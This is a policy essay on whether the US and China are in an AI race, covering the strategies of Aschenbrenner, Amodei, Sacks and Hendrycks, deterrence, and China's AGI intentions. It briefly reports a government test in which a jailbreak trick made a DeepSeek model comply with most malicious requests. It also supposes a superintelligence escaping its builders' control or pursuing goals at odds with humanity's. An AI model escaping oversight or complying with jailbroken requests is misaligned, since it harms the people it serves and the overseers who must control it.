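Leopold Aschenbrenner made the starkest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of two or three years in AI would be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at twenty to thirty years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition destroyed it in a hundred hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead in AI would have the same effect because he expects superintelligent systems to do a century's worth of military research in less than a decade.

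He thought China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He therefore wanted those companies to lock down their research, build their data centres at home and work with the armed forces. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted safety norms and limits on the spread of new weapons.

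Dario Amodei's plan gives allies a larger role. In 2024 he called it an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would together stay ahead in AI. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would damage America's own security, and says some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Under the fuller version in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join from the start by meeting the same standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would make his offer to rivals after winning.

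In *2028* (2026), Amodei's company, Anthropic, says it wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. It estimated in May 2026 that they were "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Yet Amodei worries about something close to that, a lead that compounds until nobody can catch up.

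### Selling it to the world

In the version put forward by David Sacks and in the 2025 AI Action Plan, the United States wins by spreading its technology. This argument relies only on the ordinary commercial expectation that customers who have built on one supplier's technology will be slow to leave, and that the supplier's government gains influence over them, so it does not depend on superintelligence. It also fits Ding and Dafoe's finding that a general-purpose technology benefits the country that spreads it best.

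In Anthropic's description of how the United States might lose this contest, Huawei and Alibaba data centres running on older chips offer cheap, adequate models across poorer countries, and Beijing gains leverage over the economies that rely on them. Like Sacks, Anthropic wants Washington to promote exports of American AI, but they disagree about whether China should be among the customers.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI resembles a nuclear weapon, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic has a better argument against Sacks's claim that sales would weaken China's motive to build its own chips. Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the export controls, so it already had the motive.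 A defender of Sacks could answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a home market without their strongest competitor.

### Deterring a dash for monopoly

Two months after his advertisement about winning the AI war, Alexandr Wang co-published a paper warning against one way of trying to win it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly", but rejects three common plans for dealing with that prospect.

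They say that leaving AI companies and chip sales unrestricted would arm terrorists and adversaries. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that the others had stopped. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission advising Congress had proposed. They argue that satellites would spot the site, and that China would not wait to find out whether the Americans would dominate it or lose control of the system.

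Their alternative is a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that saw a rival making a bid for monopoly could threaten to disable the project, at first by spying and covert interference, then by open cyberattack, and in the extreme by striking data centres. If every state expected this, none would try. States would still compete in chipmaking, drones and economic growth, and would cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorists. The standoff would delay superintelligence, so having time for safety work would not depend on any one state's lead.

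Deterrence of this kind depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was close to a breakthrough. He adds that threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance which actions count as escalation and by using inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report a verdict without revealing secrets. But inspectors who could reliably tell a bid for monopoly from ordinary business could also do much to verify a moratorium, which Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss partly because it lacks verification.

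The three strategies depend on the premises as follows.

| Premise | Get there first and deny rivals chips | Spread American technology | Deter any monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confers great power | Yes, possibly decisive power | Yes, but economic influence is enough | Yes, possibly decisive power |
| Rivals will build it anyway | Yes | Yes, or there would be no competing supplier | Yes, unless threats or inspections restrain them |
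| Some rivals' leadership would be worse | Yes | Only that relying on their technology would be worse | No, because any state's monopoly would threaten the rest |
| A lead can be gained and kept | Yes, for at least a few years | Yes, in market share | No, because rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly |
| A lead buys time for safety | Only for those who want the race to serve safety too | No | No, because the standoff buys the time |

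### Objections and replies

#### Would AI confer that much power?

James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, gives the most direct reason to doubt it. He concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, following a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks.

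Amodei replies that powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by finding submarines, manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons or blinding the satellites that detect launches. It might also let a government take over another country through propaganda and surveillance, with no single moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that perhaps none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. He also says that defences against drones and cyberattacks could keep pace only if the defender had comparably powerful AI.

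These are good reasons not to fall far behind, but they do not show that a country must be first, because two states with comparable AI could defend themselves against each other. Amodei argues for winning on the grounds that self-improvement may make even a small lead impossible to close. The case for being first therefore depends heavily on self-improvement compounding for a long time, which Arbel and Tokson doubt. Amodei also worries that even if power were balanced and autocracies left their neighbours alone, they could become impossible to overthrow at home. That would still be a reason to deny them chips.

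#### Would rivals build it regardless?

Two states might both stop if each could see that the other had. Aschenbrenner calls such hopes "fanciful". He contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A state that broke an AI agreement with a secret crash programme might gain a decisive advantage within months, and each side would expect the other to try. But the comparison assumes that a few months' lead would be decisive. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, states would gain less by cheating and an agreement would be easier to keep, so the second premise depends partly on the first.

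The phrase "whatever any one state does" is also too strong, given Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that they have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. To that extent, Chinese progress depends on American progress, and slower American progress would slow the Chinese laboratories too. It would not stop them, since Anthropic says they also have world-class researchers.

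#### Would a rival's leadership be worse?

Defenders first warn that AI could make repression easier. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that would never refuse, so a ruler would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

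The second reason is safety. Anthropic reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but CAISI ran the test. The results are better evidence of how easily people can misuse today's models than of which country would keep control of a superintelligent one.

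Amodei thinks democracies could also abuse advanced AI. He ranks democracies that have it second, after the Chinese Communist Party, on his list of governments and organisations that might use it to seize power, and he includes AI companies on the list too. He wants a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Stefan Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Those who defend treating AI as a contest can answer only that a lead would give a country time to make sure it kept control.

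#### Can a country keep a lead?

American companies have a huge advantage in hardware. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation, smuggling and the use of American chips in foreign data centres, which the export rules did not cover when it wrote. Prosecutors had charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic argues that closing these routes could extend the American lead to a year or two. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote use targets one of them, so the coming year should partly test that argument.

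Algorithmic secrets are harder to keep from China than chips are. Aschenbrenner's plan requires American laboratories to keep Chinese spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for keeping terrorists and rogue insiders from the most dangerous models. They think that defending against a superpower would take years of extreme effort and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. If they are right, an American lead in algorithms will be short-lived, and any durable lead will have to come from chips.

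A lead also depends on political will. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to respond to AI as a security emergency, but it loosened export controls and encouraged commercial deals.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead would give the United States more room for caution. With a lead of two months, he says, it would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear that China was about to start its own. With two years, it could give up part of the lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical point or moving much of its computing power to research on keeping AI systems under control. Amodei makes a similar proposal, in which chip controls would slow autocracies for a few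 years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

Tight races seem likely to make people reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a greater than one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

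But a lead's value for safety depends on how a country gets it. A country that cuts its own testing to move a year ahead has already given up some safety, and will lose part of the lead if it resumes the tests. If it is ahead because its rival lacks chips, it can use the year for safety work without having made that sacrifice. The safety argument therefore supports Amodei's chip controls much better than it supports lighter rules for American companies, although politicians have used the race with China to justify both.

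The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. A government that believes its lead is twelve months but cannot rule out six can delay for less than six months if it wants to be sure of staying ahead. Anthropic calls current estimates of the gap "necessarily uncertain", and a rival may have better models than it has released, or may have stolen the leader's. By Anthropic's estimate, the United States was several months ahead in May, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month race than to his comfortable two-year lead.

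Even a government that knows its country is a year ahead may not use that time to slow down, because the more decisive it thinks AI will be, the more it will want to extend the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate an intelligence explosion with a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a six-month delay would mean giving up five years of progress at the old speed, just when Aschenbrenner thinks a delay might be most needed. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump wanted to keep the lead.

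A company is even less free to pause than a government. The United States may be months ahead of China, but its leading companies are close behind one another, and one that stopped alone for six months would lose its place to a competitor. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would bind all of them by law. It would require outside testing of the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and let the government block a model's release. Such a law would require companies to use the lead for safety, rather than leaving it optional. However, blocking a model's release would not by itself stop a company from using that model to build the next one, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin.

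Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason, which does not require anyone to hold a lead. In the collection that includes Fearon and Mueller, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, and a government that expected AI to be decisive would have little reason to reveal how close it was to AGI.

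### After the calls to slow down

The executives' calls for a slowdown divided people who had all wanted America to win. In a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), Marc Thiessen argued against slowing down. He wrote that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more, but that it might not get a second chance with AI. He quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who said a country that fell behind in a self-improving technology might never catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Taken literally, the argument also gives the United States a reason to relax a little. If followers cannot catch up, then China, which is behind on Anthropic's estimate, cannot catch up unless America slows down a great deal.

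Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that America had to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report on his remarks in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who believed that both American camps wanted to contain China. Amodei fits that description, since he had asked for tighter chip controls throughout. In January he had called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or slow it substantially, because autocracies would carry on. According to Bauschard, his September essay still treated a Chinese lead as a grave danger. A slowdown is compatible with that concern if it uses up only part of America's lead, but Washington had not yet secured the lead of a year or two that his company wanted.

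In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead is larger than it looks. He assumes that pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is good for safety, and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead. American models may be only a few months ahead, but by his estimate the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, an advantage that would take China years to match. The United States could limit the computing power that companies spend on frontier research, keep using AI throughout its economy and armed forces, and remain stronger overall. Parrack and Brose disagree about what a lead consists of. If computing power matters most, a country with plenty of it can lose a few months in research and recover them later, but those months could decide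 the contest if self-improving models matter more.

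## What is the case against the race framing?

Some critics of the race framing think talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing. Others think a real race would be reckless, or fear what would happen if somebody won it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished these three dangers in 2018, and most later criticism develops one of them.

Talk of a race can make precautions such as ethics reviews look like obstacles to being first. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warns that developers may then drop such "impediments", and Chatham House (2023) says governments might keep their ethical principles but value them only as a way of getting ahead. An actual race puts pressure on developers even if nobody calls it one. A developer that spends three months on testing may fall three months behind a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less. States that fear falling behind may also end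 up fighting. If somebody wins, power would be dangerously concentrated, because everyone else would have to trust the winner not to abuse an overwhelming advantage.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that military AI was going to be a race, and that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Arbel and Tokson, who quote Hegseth, agree that companies would compete anyway. But they think fear of lawsuits would normally make companies test their systems, and that a government in a hurry gives them an excuse not to. A defender of the race framing could reply that officials would have to weigh delay against error whatever words they used. Even so, a general rule that speed comes first ignores differences between systems. Hegseth may be right about some and wrong about others, since a faulty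 translation tool does much less damage than a faulty targeting system.

### Would a race for superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of people who want to race and argue that these premises are reasons not to. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The advantage would be decisive only if progress came in a sudden leap, since rivals could match gradual gains, and if the system could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

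A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack before the system is finished. It could begin with a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running this risk:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing to build it, and there is no need to race against it.
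- The leader might keep its project secret. But electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give it away, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- The rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win. But that requires a close race, in which nobody has the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

Loss of control is the next danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is overall, but they argue that it is more likely and worse if superintelligence is decisive. A sudden leap in capability would leave researchers little time to check whether methods that controlled one system still worked on a much stronger one. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control.

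Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of a superintelligence, it might lose the democracy it was trying to protect. The few people who ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. A superintelligence that obeyed its operators would be as useful for a coup in Washington as for the repression that Aschenbrenner fears from dictators. A project run quickly and in secret would also leave Congress and the public little chance to set limits.

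#### Could two rivals hold back?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers turn the choice of whether to race into a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People who accept the dangers may still think a race is inevitable if they see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

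Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A state can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If superintelligence is decisive, a state that holds back alone will be at its rival's mercy. Scoring that outcome as −20 instead of 0 means the state should hold back only if it is more than about 72% sure that its rival will too. If a government values winning alone at 11, more than the 10 it gets from mutual restraint, no amount of trust can justify holding back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who believes that an American-led world would be much safer than a shared one might value winning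 that highly.

Verification is the other weak point. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military systems look alike and countries use AI widely. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and they think states could give it up more easily because no economy would yet depend on it. But the companies that train the largest models also sell them and use them to write code for the next ones, so an inspector would have to distinguish a better product from a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also admit that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Kreps and colleagues judge traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and suggest new arrangements, including an "AI cartel"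 that would separate military from civilian uses.

These objections weaken the hope of a treaty more than they weaken the warning against racing, because a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would still be dangerous if nobody could verify an agreement to avoid one. But the warning applies only to a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can preserve a general technological lead without such a race, so their argument does not apply to David Sacks's plan to win customers for American chips.

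#### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, but are less sure that anyone would attack to stop a superintelligence project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if the rival's systems were visibly improving themselves.

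War could also start in more familiar ways. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side might enter a crisis thinking it was stronger. China and the United States might already fight over Taiwan, which also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. None of these dangers requires superintelligence, so they should worry even people who find it far-fetched.

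Finally, Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could start a race and then lose it. But a country can also lose by refusing to compete, so while the risk of defeat is a good reason not to provoke a race, it is a poor reason to leave one that has already begun.

Rendall and colleagues also fear that the least cautious developer will decide what happens to everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Defenders of racing use the same fact to argue that a careful country should get there first. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing safety methods instead. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing safety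 methods makes sense even between states that are racing. A government might still hesitate to share a method for controlling models if it also made them more useful.

### Do fewer rules make a country stronger?

If superintelligence would not give a country a decisive advantage, racing for it is less dangerous, but a country also gains less by being first. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. Many defenders of the race framing would answer that a temporary lead can still be valuable, and that a lead of a year or two would be worth some sacrifice.

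In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against giving up safety rules even if the rivalry is real. The case for giving them up depends on three assumptions that Abiri rejects: that the resulting lead will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that moving faster makes the country safer overall.

Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that drops its safety rules to gain a few months' lead may soon lose that lead and still not have the rules back. Tighter chip controls might make the lead last longer, but they don't require a country to drop its safety rules.

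Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental regulation, and one review of it found generally small effects on competitiveness. China's AI rules offer a closer comparison. Regulators there require a model to give "correct" answers to at least 90% of a set of test questions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some companies waited months for approval when the rules took effect in 2023, and others abandoned generative AI for industrial uses. China's leading companies still began to produce competitive models, even though the country's best models had been far behind American ones when the rules took effect and the gap had seemed likely to widen.

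The Chinese case shows that a country can impose burdensome tests and still catch up, but not that the tests helped. Chinese companies could also learn from American models, and the leader in a field has no one ahead to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a more modest claim than Abiri does. It argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. That is enough to answer politicians who say that any rule will hand victory to China, but it would not justify a rule that stopped frontier research for a year.

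Abiri expects deregulation to weaken security. In the near term, it would help people who run cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, because fewer rules would require them to disclose where content came from. Later, it would make biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually it would remove the means of keeping AGI under control. If every country dropped its rules because the others might, all of them would be more exposed to these threats.

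This argument is somewhat at odds with Abiri's claim that capabilities spread within months. If they do, an American rule that keeps a dangerous skill out of American models will help for only a few months, until a foreign model has it. Rules that don't depend on who built the model avoid this problem. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous one whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese model or a textbook. Screening also barely slows AI developers, so fear of losing a race is no reason to oppose it.

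### Would slowing America slow China too?

Some critics think that American rules would also slow China. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis. The rope stands mainly for distillation from American models, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese companies rely on because they have so little computing power.

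American progress helps Chinese companies even when they don't copy it. Before OpenAI released o1, researchers suspected that letting a model work longer on a problem would give it new abilities, but did not know whether the approach would work on a large scale. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and redirected their efforts towards it.

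If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably close the remaining gap and then continue at a slower pace of their own, and they might not choose to slow down any further. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow AI development, and described the leading Chinese models as almost on a par with American ones.

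How much the United States would lose therefore depends on what its rules restrict. If the government holds back a new model for three months of testing, Chinese companies cannot distil it in that time, although they might steal it. American companies would lose sales, which matters most to people who think the contest is for customers, but the technical lead might hardly change. A limit on research is riskier because it would let China catch up for a while, and the United States would be relying on Parrack being right about its advantage in computing power. The speedboat comparison is a good argument for testing models before release but a weaker one for slowing research.

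### Could a false story about a race come true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related observation that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If that is right, a law binding all those companies would relieve much of the pressure to race without an agreement with China.

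Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" because acting on it could make it true through the security dilemma. Chinese leaders who wanted AI mainly to raise productivity might hear American talk of dominance, see the chip controls, and put more money into AGI in case the Americans were building a decisive weapon.

Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark suggests that American race talk can weaken the people in China whom Washington would need for an agreement on safety, though it is only one person's remark and doesn't show that Chinese policy changed.

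Nuclear weapons are a stronger precedent. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl point out that the United States built up its nuclear arsenal partly because it wrongly believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets were ahead. A government that overestimates its rival can start a real arms race.

Defenders of the race framing have two good replies. First, China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before the American alarm began, so American talk cannot have created all of its ambition. Second, the incentives to compete may be strong regardless of the rhetoric. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about what China is trying to do, so only evidence of its plans and spending can settle it.

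#### Why a false belief might last

American fears of China are much older than AI. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) found that American coverage of AI competition in 2022 and 2023 often recycled old racial stereotypes. One was the "clash of civilisations", the idea that East and West are too different to cooperate. Another was "techno-Orientalism", which casts Asian people as technologically advanced but devious or machine-like. Americans applied similar images to Japan in the 1980s, when they feared its carmakers. In 1982 two white men in Michigan killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, after one of them reportedly blamed people like him for lost jobs in the car industry. McInerney compares that period with the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, in which the US Justice Department looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions.

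Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* gives a more recent example of suspicion that went beyond the evidence. By May 2026 some people were suggesting that Chinese propaganda was partly behind American opposition to data centres, but experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think China was driving that opposition in any meaningful way.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would reply that they object to the Chinese Communist Party, not to Chinese people. China is also a nuclear-armed rival, which Japan was not, and a warning about it can be true even if it resembles an old prejudice. McInerney interprets the language of selected articles and does not measure how common the stereotypes are, so her work cannot show how much of the fear of China comes from racism. But it gives people who fear the Chinese government a practical reason to choose their words and policies carefully,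 because driving away the Chinese researchers at American AI companies would weaken the United States.

If China is not racing for dominance, evidence can in principle correct the American belief that it is, although old prejudices may slow this. If China is racing, the United States cannot end the race by describing it differently, and would need an agreement that both sides could check. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is therefore most useful early on, because the story of a race becomes true once Beijing joins one in the belief that Washington is already racing.

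## Is China racing for the same prize?

Chinese leaders clearly want their country to be strong in AI. It is less clear that they want the prize Leopold Aschenbrenner and some of Biden's officials had in mind, which was to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. They might instead want an economy that uses AI everywhere and doesn't depend on foreign chips. Either goal would call for large budgets and ambitious speeches, so ambition alone is weak evidence of which one they have.

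A state-led race to superintelligence should produce more specific evidence. The government would name superintelligence as a goal, at least to the officials responsible for it. It would concentrate computing power in a few enormous clusters and try to match its rival's spending. It would stop companies from giving away their best models, and the armed forces would probably help direct the work. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, used a similar list in *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026), adding that a government in a hurry would import every advanced American chip it could get.

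### What officials say they want

China's main plan for using AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times and has a chapter on computing power. AGI appears only in an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complains is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

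Even that phrase may mean less than it seems to, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, used it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then contrasted it with "specialised" AI, which can do only particular tasks. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer in a Chinese race to AGI and a sceptic, counts this as a point for the sceptic, and Chan agrees. But the passage Chan translates also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise and draw inferences as people do, which is close to what many Americans mean by AGI. That description still falls far short of an intelligence explosion, and nothing in the passage suggests that whoever gets there first wins.

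*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues by contrast that China is pursuing AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute dedicated to AGI. Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai later adopted AGI programmes, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The paper also argues that the Party sees frontier research and the spread of AI as supporting each other. If so, the AI+ Initiative's focus on uses in places like factories and hospitals isn't enough on its own to show that China has no interest in AGI.

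The rest of the Jamestown argument is weaker. Jamestown quotes passages from the AI+ document about AI agents and large models, but adds the word "AGI" itself. It admits that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". By that reasoning, no speech about AI could count against the theory. Chan draws the opposite conclusion from the same April 2025 Politburo session, because Xi called AI a strategic technology there and did not mention AGI. The local programmes are also more modest than their titles suggest. ChinaTalk's sceptic says they emphasise health care, government services and urban management. When the industry ministry made AGI a funding priority, it described projects aiming for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

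Some Chinese researchers may be looking for AGI by a different route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. The absence of giant computing clusters therefore shows that the state isn't copying the American approach, but it is weaker evidence of whether the state wants general intelligence at all. Still, backing several unproven methods at once looks more like ordinary science policy than an all-out race.

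Official language about superintelligence grew stronger in November 2026. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may represent only the journal's own view. But it makes it harder to say that the Chinese leadership regards superintelligence as an American fantasy, because, as ChinaTalk's believer had argued, people who don't expect transformative AI have no reason to fear it. Someone who does expect it might want to prevent it or to get it first, and the article is consistent with either.

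### What company leaders say they want

The people who run Chinese AI companies are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as only the starting point for a superintelligence that could improve itself. Robin Li of Baidu has been more doubtful, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach AGI.

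In 2026 discussion in China, as in America, turned to AI that builds better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is at least one exception.

These are companies' goals, and China's government may not share them. But Chinese companies could build superintelligence without their government seeking it. If Zhipu trained a model that could design its own successors, the Party would have to decide what to do with it, and Chinese technology companies have little power to resist such decisions. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was once a premier's honoured guest, but regulators later cracked down on his company.

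Chinese executives seem less convinced than Americans that the first to reach AGI keeps the advantage. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, argued at a Beijing conference that once somebody shows that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. A country that expects to catch up has less reason to worry about coming second, though that expectation might be wrong if AI self-improvement made a lead impossible to close.

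### Money, computing power and chips

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, more than its total capital spending over the previous decade. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan (2026) compared this with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The Bank of China has promised about $140 billion over five years, but that money is also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

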